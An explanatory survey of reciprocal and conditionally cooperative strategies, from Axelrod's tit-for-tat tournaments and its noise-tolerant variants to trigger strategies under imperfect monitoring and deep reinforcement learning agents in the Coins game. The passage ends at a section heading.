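# Reciprocal and conditionally cooperative strategies for deep reinforcement learning agents

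## The problem: cooperating with a partner who may cheat

A conditionally cooperative strategy cooperates with another player only while that player's behaviour passes some test. The best known is tit-for-tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies its partner's last move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made it famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) after it won both of the computer tournaments he ran, and it is now a standard model of how selfish players can keep up cooperation with nobody to enforce it. Since about 2017, researchers have tried to build the same ability into deep reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that use a neural network to learn, by trial and error, to collect as much reward as they can. These agents act in worlds with many situations and many possible moves, where copying the partner's last move makes little sense and a replacement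 has been hard to find.

The setting is always a social dilemma, a game in which mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff but each player gains by departing from it. In one of Axelrod's examples, two countries that tax each other's exports would both do better under free trade, but each is better off keeping its own barriers, whatever the other does.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and many times

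The Prisoner's Dilemma strips such situations down to one simultaneous choice. Each of two players either cooperates or defects, without knowing what the other will do. In Axelrod's version the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 5 instead of 3. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. Defecting earns more either way, so two selfish players both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

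Game theorists label the four payoffs with letters: T for the temptation to cheat a cooperator (5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). A Prisoner's Dilemma requires T > R > P > S. It also requires 2R > T + S, so that players earn more by cooperating than by taking turns cheating each other, which here would average 2.5 a round. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) use a wider class of dilemmas, in which players may defect out of greed (T > R), fear of a defecting partner (P > S), or both, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

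In theory, repeating the game does not lead to cooperation if the players know how many rounds they will play. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, because no later round depends on it. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Cooperation becomes possible when the players do not know which round will be the last.

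A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reflects both the chance that the game will stop and the players' impatience. A point in the next round is worth γ of a point now. (Axelrod writes w for it, and some later papers write δ.) One point a round for ever is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). If γ = 0.9 and the partner plays tit-for-tat, steady cooperation is worth 3 × 10 = 30. Constant defection earns 5 once and 1 a round from then on, which is worth 5 + 9 = 14. Cheating every other round earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth 5/(1 − γ²), or about 26. Because tit-for-tat remembers only one move, no other pattern of cheating beats the best of these three. Steady cooperation is worth more than constant defection when γ exceeds 1/2, and more than alternation when γ exceeds 2/3.

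A best response to a partner's strategy is one that earns the player the most against it. Axelrod's first proposition is that when future payoffs matter enough, no single strategy is a best response to every partner. Always defecting is a best response to a partner who always defects, but a player should never defect against a partner who cooperates until the player first defects and then defects forever. An agent that doesn't know its partner's strategy can therefore hope only to do well against many kinds of partner.

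Two strategies that are best responses to each other form a Nash equilibrium. Constant defection on both sides is one, however patient the players are. In a game without errors, two patient tit-for-tat players are also in equilibrium, because tit-for-tat earns 3 a round against itself, the same as unconditional cooperation would. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, write that two tit-for-tat players are not in equilibrium, because the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate always. Their claim does hold under a stricter test, which requires a best response from every situation that could arise. After a stray defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns punishing each other, and whichever player is due to punish would gain by cooperating instead. Either way, being worth committing to and forming an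 equilibrium with its own copy are different properties of a strategy.

### Games with many states

A Markov game adds a state that changes as the players act. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions for each player, $A_1$ and $A_2$, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and both players' actions, and a reward function $R_i(s, a_1, a_2)$ for each player $i$. The single-round Prisoner's Dilemma is a special case with one state and two actions per player. A policy $\pi_i$ gives the probability that player $i$ takes each action in each state. When players see only part of the state, their policies depend on what they observe.

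The value function gives what a player can expect to earn, from a given state onwards, if both players stick to given policies:

$$V_i(s, \pi_1, \pi_2) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_i(s_t, a_{1,t}, a_{2,t})\right], \quad s_0 = s.$$

The action-value function, or Q function, $Q_i(s, a, \pi_1, \pi_2)$, is player $i$'s expected discounted reward if a player takes action $a$ in state $s$ and both players follow their policies afterwards. The difference between the Q-values of two actions is the long-run gain from choosing one over the other, and an agent can compute it for its partner's actions as well as its own.

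Reciprocity also requires memory, because a policy can reward a partner's earlier cooperation only if it has some record of it. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that if the state shows only the agents' current positions, it doesn't include how the partner has behaved, so a policy that depends only on the state cannot reciprocate.

With a handful of states a program can keep its Q-values in a table. A screen full of pixels has far too many states for that, so deep reinforcement learning puts a neural network in the table's place: the state goes in, and one estimated Q-value per action comes out. In the version that Leibo and colleagues use, each agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one, in order to explore. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ that brought reward $r$, training moves the old estimate part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted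 value of the best next action:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a') - Q_i(s,a)\right],$$

where α sets the size of the correction. Over millions of steps, news of distant rewards works its way back to the actions that led to them. Policy-gradient methods train a network that puts out the action probabilities directly, and raise the probability of actions that did better than expected.

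In self-play, agents learn by playing against each other or against copies of themselves, and each usually treats the other as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph on how game theory and reinforcement learning correspond, notes that this treatment is exact only while the other agent's policy stays fixed. When both learn at once, each faces an environment whose rules keep changing.

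The result of self-play depends heavily on the reward. Lerer and Peysakhovich train agents once with selfish rewards and once with cooperative ones. In the selfish run, each agent receives its own reward, and nothing guarantees that training will converge. In the cooperative run, both agents receive the sum of the two rewards, so they can be treated as a single player and the ordinary theory of single-agent learning applies. Neither run yields a reciprocal agent. The selfish run tends towards mutual defection, and the cooperative run produces agents that a cheat can exploit. Giving selfish agents a memory does not by itself solve the problem, because constant mutual defection remains an equilibrium they can learn.

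### Coins

Lerer and Peysakhovich also introduced Coins, a small game that much of the later work uses. Two players, red and blue, move around a 5-by-5 board where red and blue coins appear from time to time. A player who steps on a coin of either colour gets 1 point. If the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The game has a small chance of ending at every step and lasts 500 steps on average.

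A coin adds 1 to the joint total if the player of its colour picks it up and subtracts 1 if the other player does. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) puts the highest joint return in its 500-step version at about 50, which means roughly 25 coins of each colour. For simplicity, this calculation assumes that the players pick up every coin and share evenly any colour they both chase. If each takes only its own colour, each earns 25. If both ignore colour, each gains 25 points from the coins it picks up and loses 25 when the other takes coins of its colour, netting zero. *JaxMARL* (2023), which presents a software library of multi-agent test games, also gives zero for players who ignore colour. If only one ignores colour, that player earns 37.5 and the other ends at −12.5. The four returns rank in the same order as the prisoner's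 dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

Coins is still used, often in altered form. *VS-Bench* (2025) tests vision-language models on it, and *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) uses a 3 by 3 board whose edges wrap round, with one coin of each colour and episodes of only 16 steps. All versions have the same dilemma, but their raw scores are not comparable.

No action in Coins is labelled "defect". A player can only step in some direction or stay put, and a step left may lead to the partner's coin, the player's own coin, or neither. Defecting takes several steps, so an observer who waits until the coin is taken detects it late. A literal tit-for-tat player would step left because its partner had just stepped left. Comparing the partner's steps with those the agent would have chosen in its place works little better, because two honest players may take different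 routes to the same coin.

Leibo and colleagues write that "cooperativeness is a property that applies to policies, not elementary actions." They define a sequential social dilemma using two disjoint sets of policies, one counted as cooperation and the other as defection. They take a policy from each set and use the long-run values of the four possible pairings in place of the matrix-game payoffs R, P, S and T. The game is a dilemma if these values satisfy the matrix-game inequalities from at least one state. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) still uses two disjoint sets of this kind.

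The difficulty is deciding which policies count as cooperative and which as defecting. In Gathering, one of the games Leibo and colleagues study, two players collect apples, and each has a beam that can knock the other out of play for a while. They call a policy cooperative if it fires the beam less often than one threshold and defecting if it fires more often than a second, higher one, and they leave policies in between unclassified. Lerer and Peysakhovich instead define cooperative policies as those that maximise the sum of both players' payoffs, and they call a game a social dilemma if no pair of such policies is an equilibrium.

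The two approaches can classify the same player differently. A player that is slow to collect its own coins but never takes its partner's does not maximise the joint payoff, so it fails the second definition, though few people would call it a cheat. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022), a set of studies in which people play Coins with artificial agents, separates a player's intentions from its competence at carrying them out, and hypothesises that an observer can infer both from the player's conduct. An agent that sees only its own disappointing score may confuse the two.

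### What a replacement for tit-for-tat has to do

Axelrod attributed the success of tit-for-tat to four properties. It is nice, meaning that it never defects first, which keeps it out of needless fights. It is provocable, meaning that it retaliates at once, so the partner has no reason to keep defecting. It is forgiving, meaning that it goes back to cooperating as soon as the partner does. It is also clear, so a partner can work out the rule and see that cheating will not be worthwhile. Unconditional cooperation is not provocable, and the strategy that defects forever after one betrayal is not forgiving. Lerer and Peysakhovich, and Eccles and colleagues, use versions of this list as the specification for their agents.

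In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a single line of code can make an agent nice, provocable, forgiving and clear. In Coins, the agent must first learn a policy that collects its own coins and leaves its partner's alone before it can be nice. It cannot respond to a theft it fails to recognise, and the more readily it suspects theft, the more often it will punish an honest partner. Its behaviour is also less clear, because the partner has to infer from a change in the agent's movements that it is being punished, and for what.

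The designer must first decide what counts as cooperation. The sum of both players' rewards is a natural measure in Coins, where the players have symmetric positions, but a more doubtful one in games with several ways to divide the gains. The designer must then decide how the agent can tell whether its partner is cooperating. This is harder when the agent cannot see everything its partner does, as in the games in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017). Finally, the designer must decide how severely and for how long the agent should respond if its partner seems to be cheating, and what would bring it back to cooperation.

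## Tit-for-tat, mistakes and forgiveness, 1980–2012

### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod's *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) reports on the first tournament, whose entrants were mostly experts in game theory. Each of their 14 programs played a 200-round match against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won by scoring the most points over all its matches. It averaged 504 points a match and the runner-up averaged 500. Unbroken mutual cooperation would have earned 600.

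Axelrod's *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) describes the second tournament, which tit-for-tat won again. The 62 entrants could study the results of the first tournament. This time they did not know how long a match would last, so they could not plan to defect in the final round.

Both of tit-for-tat's wins depended partly on which programs entered and how they were scored. Tit-for-tat defects only after its partner has, so it can never outscore its partner in a match. Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, point out that it would have come last in the first tournament if programs had been ranked by how many opponents they beat. They also divided the programs into three groups of five, in every possible way, and sent the group winners to a final. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these two-stage tournaments, and the original runner-up won 30%.

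The second tournament's result is more robust. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the surviving Fortran programs and replayed the tournament 25,000 times with different random numbers. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the replays. A program by Otto Borufsen, which came third in the original tournament, won 31%.

Knight and colleagues then flipped 1% of all moves at random, from cooperation to defection or the reverse. Overall cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. Borufsen's program, which came tenth, plays much like tit-for-tat, but it has routines for breaking out of alternating or mutual defection, and every 25 moves it checks how often its partner has cooperated. They concede that the test is a little unfair, since many entrants would have planned for errors if the rules had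 included them.

### One mistake between two tit-for-tat players

Suppose players A and B both use tit-for-tat and have been cooperating. In one round A defects by accident, so A earns 5 points and B earns 0. In the next round B copies A's defection while A copies B's cooperation, so B earns 5 and A earns 0. Then A copies B's defection, and the players keep taking turns defecting. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they earned when both cooperated.

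Only another mistake can end this alternation. If the player due to defect cooperates by accident, both have just cooperated, so mutual cooperation resumes. If the player due to cooperate defects by accident, both have just defected, so they keep defecting, each earning 1 point a round, until another mistake restarts the alternation.

A long game therefore consists of phases of peace, alternation and mutual defection. If each player slips with the same small probability, all phases last equally long on average, because a slip by either player ends any of them. Every second phase is an alternation. The phases in between are peace or mutual defection, equally often. Over time the players spend a quarter of their rounds cooperating together, a quarter defecting together, and a quarter in each of the two one-sided outcomes. Each player's average is

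$$\frac{3 + 0 + 5 + 1}{4} = 2.25,$$

which is what two players would earn by tossing coins.

This result does not depend on the error rate. Rarer slips make every phase proportionally longer, so the share of time spent in each phase stays the same. Rarer slips do delay the damage. If each player slips once in 100 moves, the first slip comes after about 50 rounds on average, and a short game may end before then. In long games no error rate is safe, and Molander (1985) found in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

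### Three repairs

Game theorists have proposed several changes to tit-for-tat. The table shows how the same accident plays out under the original rule and three of these variants, with both players using the same rule in each case. C stands for cooperate and D for defect, and A's move is listed first.

| Rule | A slips | Next round | Round after | Round after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
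| Generous tit-for-tat | D, C | C, C with probability 33% | C, C with probability 56% | C, C with probability 70% |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | D, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| Win-stay lose-shift | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

**Generous tit-for-tat** always cooperates after the partner cooperates, and cooperates with some probability q after the partner defects. When two players using it are retaliating against each other, each has a chance q of cooperating instead when its turn to retaliate comes, which ends the cycle. With q = 1/3, they retaliate twice on average before both cooperate again.

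The more generous the player, the sooner feuds end, but too much generosity makes cheating profitable. Consider a patient partner who defects once and then goes back to cooperating. The defection brings T − R = 2 extra points. In the next round the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − q, and each retaliation costs the partner R − S = 3 points. Cheating does not pay as long as 2 ≤ 3(1 − q), so q can be at most 1/3. A partner who defects constantly earns 5q + (1 − q) a round, which stays below 3 until q reaches 1/2. In general the limit is the smaller of the two values:

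$$q_{\max} = \min\left\{1 - \frac{T-R}{R-S},\ \frac{R-P}{T-P}\right\}.$$

With a discount factor γ, retaliation counts for less because it comes a round later, and the first limit falls to 1 − 2/(3γ). This is about 0.26 at γ = 0.9 and zero at γ = 2/3, which leaves no room for generosity.

Molander concluded that some unconditional generosity repairs tit-for-tat without exposing the player to exploitation. Below the limit, this is true in the sense that no partner earns more by cheating than by cooperating, but generosity can still lower the player's own payoff. Against a constant defector, a player with q = 1/3 earns 0.67 a round, while plain tit-for-tat would settle at 1. At exactly q = 1/3, a patient partner who defects every other round earns 3 on average, the same as one who always cooperates, while the generous player's average falls to about 2.17. A cautious designer would set q somewhat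 below the limit, and would face much the same choice in setting the tolerance of a deep agent.

*Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grim, 1996) credits Nowak and Sigmund (1992) with showing that tit-for-tat does not finally win out in a population prone to random error. Generous strategies can also do well without errors. When Knight and colleagues added the entries from a later tournament to Axelrod's field, a generous tit-for-tat with q = 0.33 finished third, one place ahead of the original tit-for-tat.

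**Contrite tit-for-tat** distinguishes justified defections from unjustified ones. A player who defects without cause loses its good standing and regains it by cooperating once. The player defects only if its partner is in bad standing and it is not. If player A defects by mistake, player B's retaliation is justified, so A keeps cooperating and both players cooperate again after one round of retaliation. Contrite tit-for-tat still answers every unprovoked defection, so cheats gain no more from it than from plain tit-for-tat.

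Contrition works only if the player at fault is the contrite one and both players agree about what happened. If a plain tit-for-tat partner defects by mistake, the contrite player retaliates with good cause, the partner copies the retaliation, and the two keep retaliating. Contrition also fails between two contrite players, A and B, if B mistakes A's cooperation for defection. B retaliates, believing it is in good standing. A sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates in turn, and they alternate defections as two tit-for-tat players would.

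*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) reports tournaments and simulations in which generous tit-for-tat did very well among players who had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit-for-tat did even better once the other players had adapted.

A player using **win-stay lose-shift**, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last move if that earned 5 or 3 and changes it if it earned 1 or 0, rather than copying its opponent. It therefore cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. If two such players are cooperating and A defects by mistake, A earns 5 and defects again, while B earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation.

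Win-stay lose-shift does badly against a constant defector. It cooperates and earns 0, defects and earns 1, then tries cooperation again, so it averages 0.5 a round while the defector alternates between 5 and 1 and averages 3. With Axelrod's payoffs, constant defection against this rule therefore earns as much in the long run as cooperation, and slightly more if the defector values earlier rounds at all more than later ones, since the 5 comes first. The rule also fails to recover from a slip when its partner plays tit-for-tat, and the two fall into a three-round cycle in which each averages 2 points a round. Wu and Axelrod judged the strategy "not robust". It is more likely to do well in games with a higher reward for mutual cooperation. Much of the theoretical interest in it, including a 1993 paper by Nowak and Sigmund, comes from evolutionary models in which players remember only the last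 round.

### How people handle mistakes

In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002) found that noise lowered people's cooperation with a partner who played strict tit-for-tat.

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 participants at Harvard play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with one another, choosing their own strategies. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points so that the other received 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. Defecting left both players' scores unchanged. In most sessions the computer flipped each move with probability 1/8. It told players when it had flipped their own move but not their partner's, so they could not tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate. Players did see the resulting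 move, unlike in games with only noisy public signals.

When cooperation gave the partner only 3 points, constant defection was the only equilibrium, and players cooperated in 32% of rounds. With the larger benefits they cooperated in 49% to 61%. For the largest benefit, the experimenters also ran sessions with fewer errors and with none:

| Chance that a move is flipped | Cooperation in all rounds | Cooperated after partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after punishing |
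|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

The third column shows what Fudenberg and colleagues call leniency, and the fourth shows forgiveness. Mistakes made people more lenient and more forgiving, and many players said afterwards that they had attributed a first defection to error. Oddly, both figures are higher at the lower error rate, and the paper does not explain why.

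The researchers estimated what mixture of 20 candidate strategies best accounted for the players' moves. With the largest benefit and an error rate of 1/8, about 7% of players used tit-for-tat, about 20% used tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, and 23% always defected. Nobody seems to have used win-stay lose-shift, although it was an equilibrium in that game. These shares are rough because games averaged only about eight rounds. The method also tends to misclassify generous tit-for-tat as a rule that waits for three defections, but a further analysis suggested that most of the leniency came from longer memories rather than random forgiveness.

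Leniency was an advantage against the estimated mixture of players, where tit-for-two-tats would earn 29.7 points a game, tit-for-tat 29.0 and constant defection 21.0. But the advantage depends on who is playing. Without errors, tit-for-two-tats would never punish a partner who defects every other round, because that partner never defects twice running. With Axelrod's payoffs, the partner would average 4 points a round. None of the participants seem to have tried this to any noticeable extent. Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2016, and FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists the attempt as successful.

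### Equilibrium and commitment

Two patient tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes are in equilibrium, but if one defects by accident, the other would gain by not retaliating. Retaliating would earn that player 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, while continuing to cooperate would earn 3 a round. A player tempted to defect every other round against tit-for-tat chooses between the same two sequences, so in both cases cooperating is better whenever the discount factor γ is greater than 2/3.

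An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no player would gain by departing from it in any situation, including those that should never arise. With Axelrod's payoffs, a pair of tit-for-tat players fails this test at every discount factor γ. If a player is patient enough to be deterred from defecting by the threat of retaliation, that player gains nothing by retaliating when the other defects. After mutual defection, a player with γ above 1/4 would gain by cooperating once, unprompted, and then returning to tit-for-tat.

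Errors produce the situations that should never arise, so the failure matters in practice. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that tit-for-tat was not an equilibrium in any version of their game with errors. Against a tit-for-tat player, it was better to always defect than to play tit-for-tat when cooperation brought the smallest benefit, and better to always cooperate when the benefit was larger, because that stopped the cycles of retaliation.

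This second result helps a player who can commit to tit-for-tat. Its partner knows that defection will be punished, and if γ exceeds 2/3, the partner's best response is to always cooperate. If either player defects by mistake, tit-for-tat retaliates at most once because the partner keeps cooperating, so both players average close to 3 when errors are rare. The figure of 2.25 is for tit-for-tat playing against a copy of itself.

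Tit-for-tat can make cooperation worthwhile even when the copying is unreliable. *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies* considers a player who repeats its partner's last move with probability p and otherwise does the opposite. For payoffs in which T + S = R + P, a self-interested partner should cooperate on every move but the last if p is greater than (T − S)/(2(R − S)). In the laboratory game with the largest benefit, where the payoffs were 8, 6, 0 and −2, the threshold is 62.5%. The partner must also recognise the rule and believe that it cannot change it.

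## Trigger strategies under imperfect observation, and algorithms that compute them, 1984–2012

### Grim trigger and the folk theorem

A player using grim trigger cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. Game theorists call this a trigger strategy, because a particular event sets off the punishment. With Axelrod's payoffs, always cooperating with such a player is worth 3/(1 − γ) and cheating is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ), the same as constant defection against tit-for-tat. Cooperation is at least as good when

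$$\gamma \geq \frac{T-R}{T-P} = \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5.$$

This is less than the 2/3 that tit-for-tat requires, because a player who cheats against grim trigger can't restore cooperation and then cheat again. Two patient grim-trigger players are also in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, unlike two tit-for-tat players, because the mutual defection that follows any cheating is itself an equilibrium. But a single mistake ends cooperation permanently. Lerer and Peysakhovich later used a deep-learning version of grim trigger as a baseline for their own agents.

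The folk theorem extends the idea behind grim trigger from one cooperative outcome to every outcome that threats can support. Andersen and Conitzer (2013), in *Fast Equilibrium Computation for Infinitely Repeated Games*, give the version for two players who care only about their long-run average payoff. A pair of payoffs is feasible if the players can reach it by mixing the game's outcomes over time. It is enforceable if each player gets at least its minimax value, the lowest payoff the other player can force on it. Every feasible and enforceable pair is the result of some Nash equilibrium. To prove this, suppose the players agree on a sequence of moves that produces the two payoffs. If one player deviates, the other holds it to its minimax value forever, so deviating gains nothing in the long run.

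In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player's minimax value is 1, because defecting always earns at least that. Both players can therefore average 3 in one equilibrium and 1 in another. In a third, they can cooperate in one round out of three while player A exploits player B in the other two. A then averages 4.33 and B averages 1, which is no worse than B would get by refusing. The folk theorem gives no reason to expect any particular one of these equilibria and no way for two strangers to settle on the same one. It also concerns pairs of strategies fitted to each other, so it is of limited help to an agent that doesn't know its partner's strategy.

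Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a version of the folk theorem in 1986 for players who discount the future, using threats that the players would actually carry out. In their two-player construction, after a defection each player keeps the other's payoff as low as possible for a limited number of rounds, and then both return to the agreed plan. If either refuses to take part in the punishment, it restarts. How patient the players must be depends on the game.

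Prajit Dutta extended the folk theorem to games with states in 1995. He required, among other conditions, that the payoffs available in the long run and the lowest payoffs players can force on each other not depend on the starting state. Otherwise a defector might move the game to a state where its partner could no longer punish it. Coins seems to satisfy this condition when play continues indefinitely, since new coins keep appearing whatever the players have done.

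### Punishment when nobody has cheated

These results assume that players see each other's moves. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, asked how a cartel could police itself without that knowledge. In their model, each firm chooses its output in secret and sees only the market price. The price may be low because a rival overproduced or because demand was weak. The firms restrict their output while the price stays above a trigger level. If it falls below that level, they compete for a fixed number of periods and then restrict output again.

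In equilibrium no firm cheats, so weak demand causes every price war, and the firms know this. They must still respond to low prices with a price war, because if low prices went unpunished, every firm would overproduce. No firm gains by sitting out a price war, because its output during the war is its best response to the others' output.

The same reasoning applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose neither player sees the other's move, but both see the same signal after each round. The signal is bad with probability p if both cooperated and with a higher probability q if one defected. If players punish after every bad signal, p is the rate of false alarms and 1 − q is the rate of missed defections. The payoffs in Axelrod's table are now averages, so players cannot work out their partner's move from their own score.

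Let V be the total discounted payoff a player expects while both cooperate. After a bad signal both players defect for a while, which reduces each player's payoff from the next round onwards by x. Then

$$V = 3 + \gamma(V - px).$$

A player who defects once gets 5 + γ(V − qx) instead. Defecting therefore gains 2 points now and costs γ(q − p)x later, so the punishment deters cheating only if γx is at least 2/(q − p). The players should choose the mildest punishment that meets this condition, because they will also suffer it after false alarms. Their average payoff per round, v = (1 − γ)V, is then

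$$v = 3 - \gamma px = 3 - \frac{p(5-3)}{q-p}.$$

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, this comes to 2.5.

The harshest available punishment is to defect forever, which lowers each player's payoff by (v − 1)/(1 − γ). In the example, this deters cheating if 1.5γ/(1 − γ) is at least 5, which means γ must be at least 10/13, or about 0.77. The table gives the corresponding figures for signals of different quality.

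| p (bad signal after cooperation) | q (bad signal after a defection) | Best average payoff | Lowest γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 2.96 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.75 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | none |

The first row is grim trigger with perfect observation. In the second row, the players miss half of all defections, but they lose nothing if they are patient, because without false alarms a cooperating pair never triggers the punishment. In the last row, the signal is so uninformative that the punishment needed to deter cheating lowers payoffs by as much as cooperation raises them.

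Patience beyond the minimum lets players use shorter punishments but does not raise the best payoff. With p = 0.1, q = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, five rounds of mutual defection deter cheating and four do not. With five rounds, the players earn a discounted average of 2.46, slightly less than the best payoff of 2.5 because the punishment is a little longer than necessary. They cooperate for ten rounds on average before a bad signal arrives, so they spend a third of their time punishing each other although neither has cheated. Grim trigger would earn them 2.05. At γ = 0.99 it would earn only 1.18, because patient players put more weight on the rounds after the inevitable false alarm.

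### Cheaper ways to punish

The payoff lost to false alarms depends only on the ratio q/p, which measures how much more likely a bad signal is after a defection. When signals come in many grades, as prices do, the players can choose which grades to punish. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti worked out the best choice for a cartel in *Optimal Cartel Equilibria with Imperfect monitoring* (1986). Pearce's later explanation, reproduced in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), is that punishing a wider range of signals more mildly generally wastes payoff, because the wider range separates good from bad behaviour less well. After each period the players therefore either restart the best equilibrium or begin the worst one.

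Suppose a very bad signal has probability 0.01 after cooperation and 0.2 after a defection. Players who punish only this signal miss four defections out of five, but they can still average a payoff of 2.89 if γ is at least 0.85. This seems to favour agents that tolerate a lot and then punish severely. However, the calculation assumes that both players know the probabilities exactly, and severe punishment substantially lowers their payoffs if the very bad signal is more common than they thought.

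In 1990 Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti published a general method for finding every payoff that players can sustain when they act on public signals. It replaces the players' plans for the future with the payoffs they expect after each signal. The calculation starts from a range of payoffs wide enough to include all the sustainable ones. It then keeps only the payoffs that players can obtain by combining some current move with future payoffs from within the range, without giving anyone a reason to cheat. Repeating this step shrinks the range until it settles. In the example with γ = 0.9, the highest symmetric payoff falls from 3 to 2.95, then to 2.905, and eventually to 2.5. The limit of 2.5 therefore applies to every equilibrium in which both players always make the same move, however elaborately they use the signals.

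To do better, the players have to stop punishing each other equally. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin showed in 1994 that patient players can come as close as they like to full cooperation if the signals are rich enough to distinguish one player's cheating from the other's. A punishment can then transfer payoff from the suspect to the partner. Three rounds of mutual defection would take 6 points from the suspect but also 6 from the partner, for a total loss of 12. If the suspect instead cooperates for two rounds while the partner defects, the suspect still loses 6 but the partner gains 4, so the total loss is 2. Contrite tit-for-tat punishes in this way after an accidental defection.

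A market price does not show who overproduced, so it cannot support such transfers. Each player knows whether it cheated, but no strategy can rely on a cheater to admit it. In 1986, Radner, Myerson and Maskin gave an example of a partnership with this problem in which every equilibrium falls short of full efficiency by at least a fixed amount, however patient the partners are.

In the 1980s, Roy Radner developed a different remedy, the review strategy. Players count the bad signals over a long block of rounds, rather than reacting to each one, and punish only if there are too many to be explained by chance. With p = 0.1, two cooperators should see about 10 bad signals in 100 rounds. If they tolerate up to 20, they will punish by mistake in fewer than one block in a thousand. A partner who always defects would produce about 50 and would almost certainly be caught.

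A partner who defects only occasionally is harder to catch. Each defection adds 0.4 bad signals on average, so a partner could defect in 25 of the 100 rounds before the expected count reached the limit. Longer blocks lower this share. In 10,000 rounds, a tolerance of 100 extra bad signals keeps false alarms about as rare, but the expected count reaches the limit after only 250 defections, or 2.5% of the rounds.

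But players who see the signals as they arrive can exploit the review. A player with few bad signals late in a block can defect safely, and one who has already exceeded the allowed number faces no further punishment for defecting. Review strategies therefore work best when players care about long-run averages and do not discount. With discounting, the limit of 2.5 still holds for players who see every signal immediately and are always punished together. The reward threshold that Peysakhovich and Lerer gave their agents in 2017 is a similar test, but it is applied continuously rather than at the end of a block.

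All of this assumes that both players see the same signals, so both know when a punishment begins. If signals are private, a player who gets a bad one does not know what its partner saw. If it is confident that the partner cooperated, it will attribute the signal to noise and prefer not to start a punishment. But if it never punishes bad signals, the partner can defect without consequence.

Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2005) studied equilibria they called belief-free, in which each player's strategy is a best response whatever private history its partner has had, so players do not need to guess what their partners have seen. One way to achieve this is for each player to make its partner indifferent between cooperating and defecting. The following rule does so when γ = 0.9 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, there is no noise. The player cooperates in the first round and then chooses according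 to what happened in the previous round.

| Own last move | Partner's last move | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 100% |
| Cooperate | Defect | 89% |
| Defect | Cooperate | 6% |
| Defect | Defect | 0% |

The partner earns a discounted average of 3 whatever it does. Defecting against a cooperating player gains it 2 points at once, but the one-in-nine chance of retaliation lowers its later payoff by 2 points on average, because forgiveness is so rare. The partner therefore loses nothing by following the same rule, and two players who follow it cooperate throughout. Noise changes the probabilities and lowers the payoff, but players can still keep each other indifferent if their signals are accurate enough. To encourage cooperation, an agent would need to retaliate more often, because an indifferent partner earns no more by cooperating than by defecting.

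### From existence proofs to algorithms

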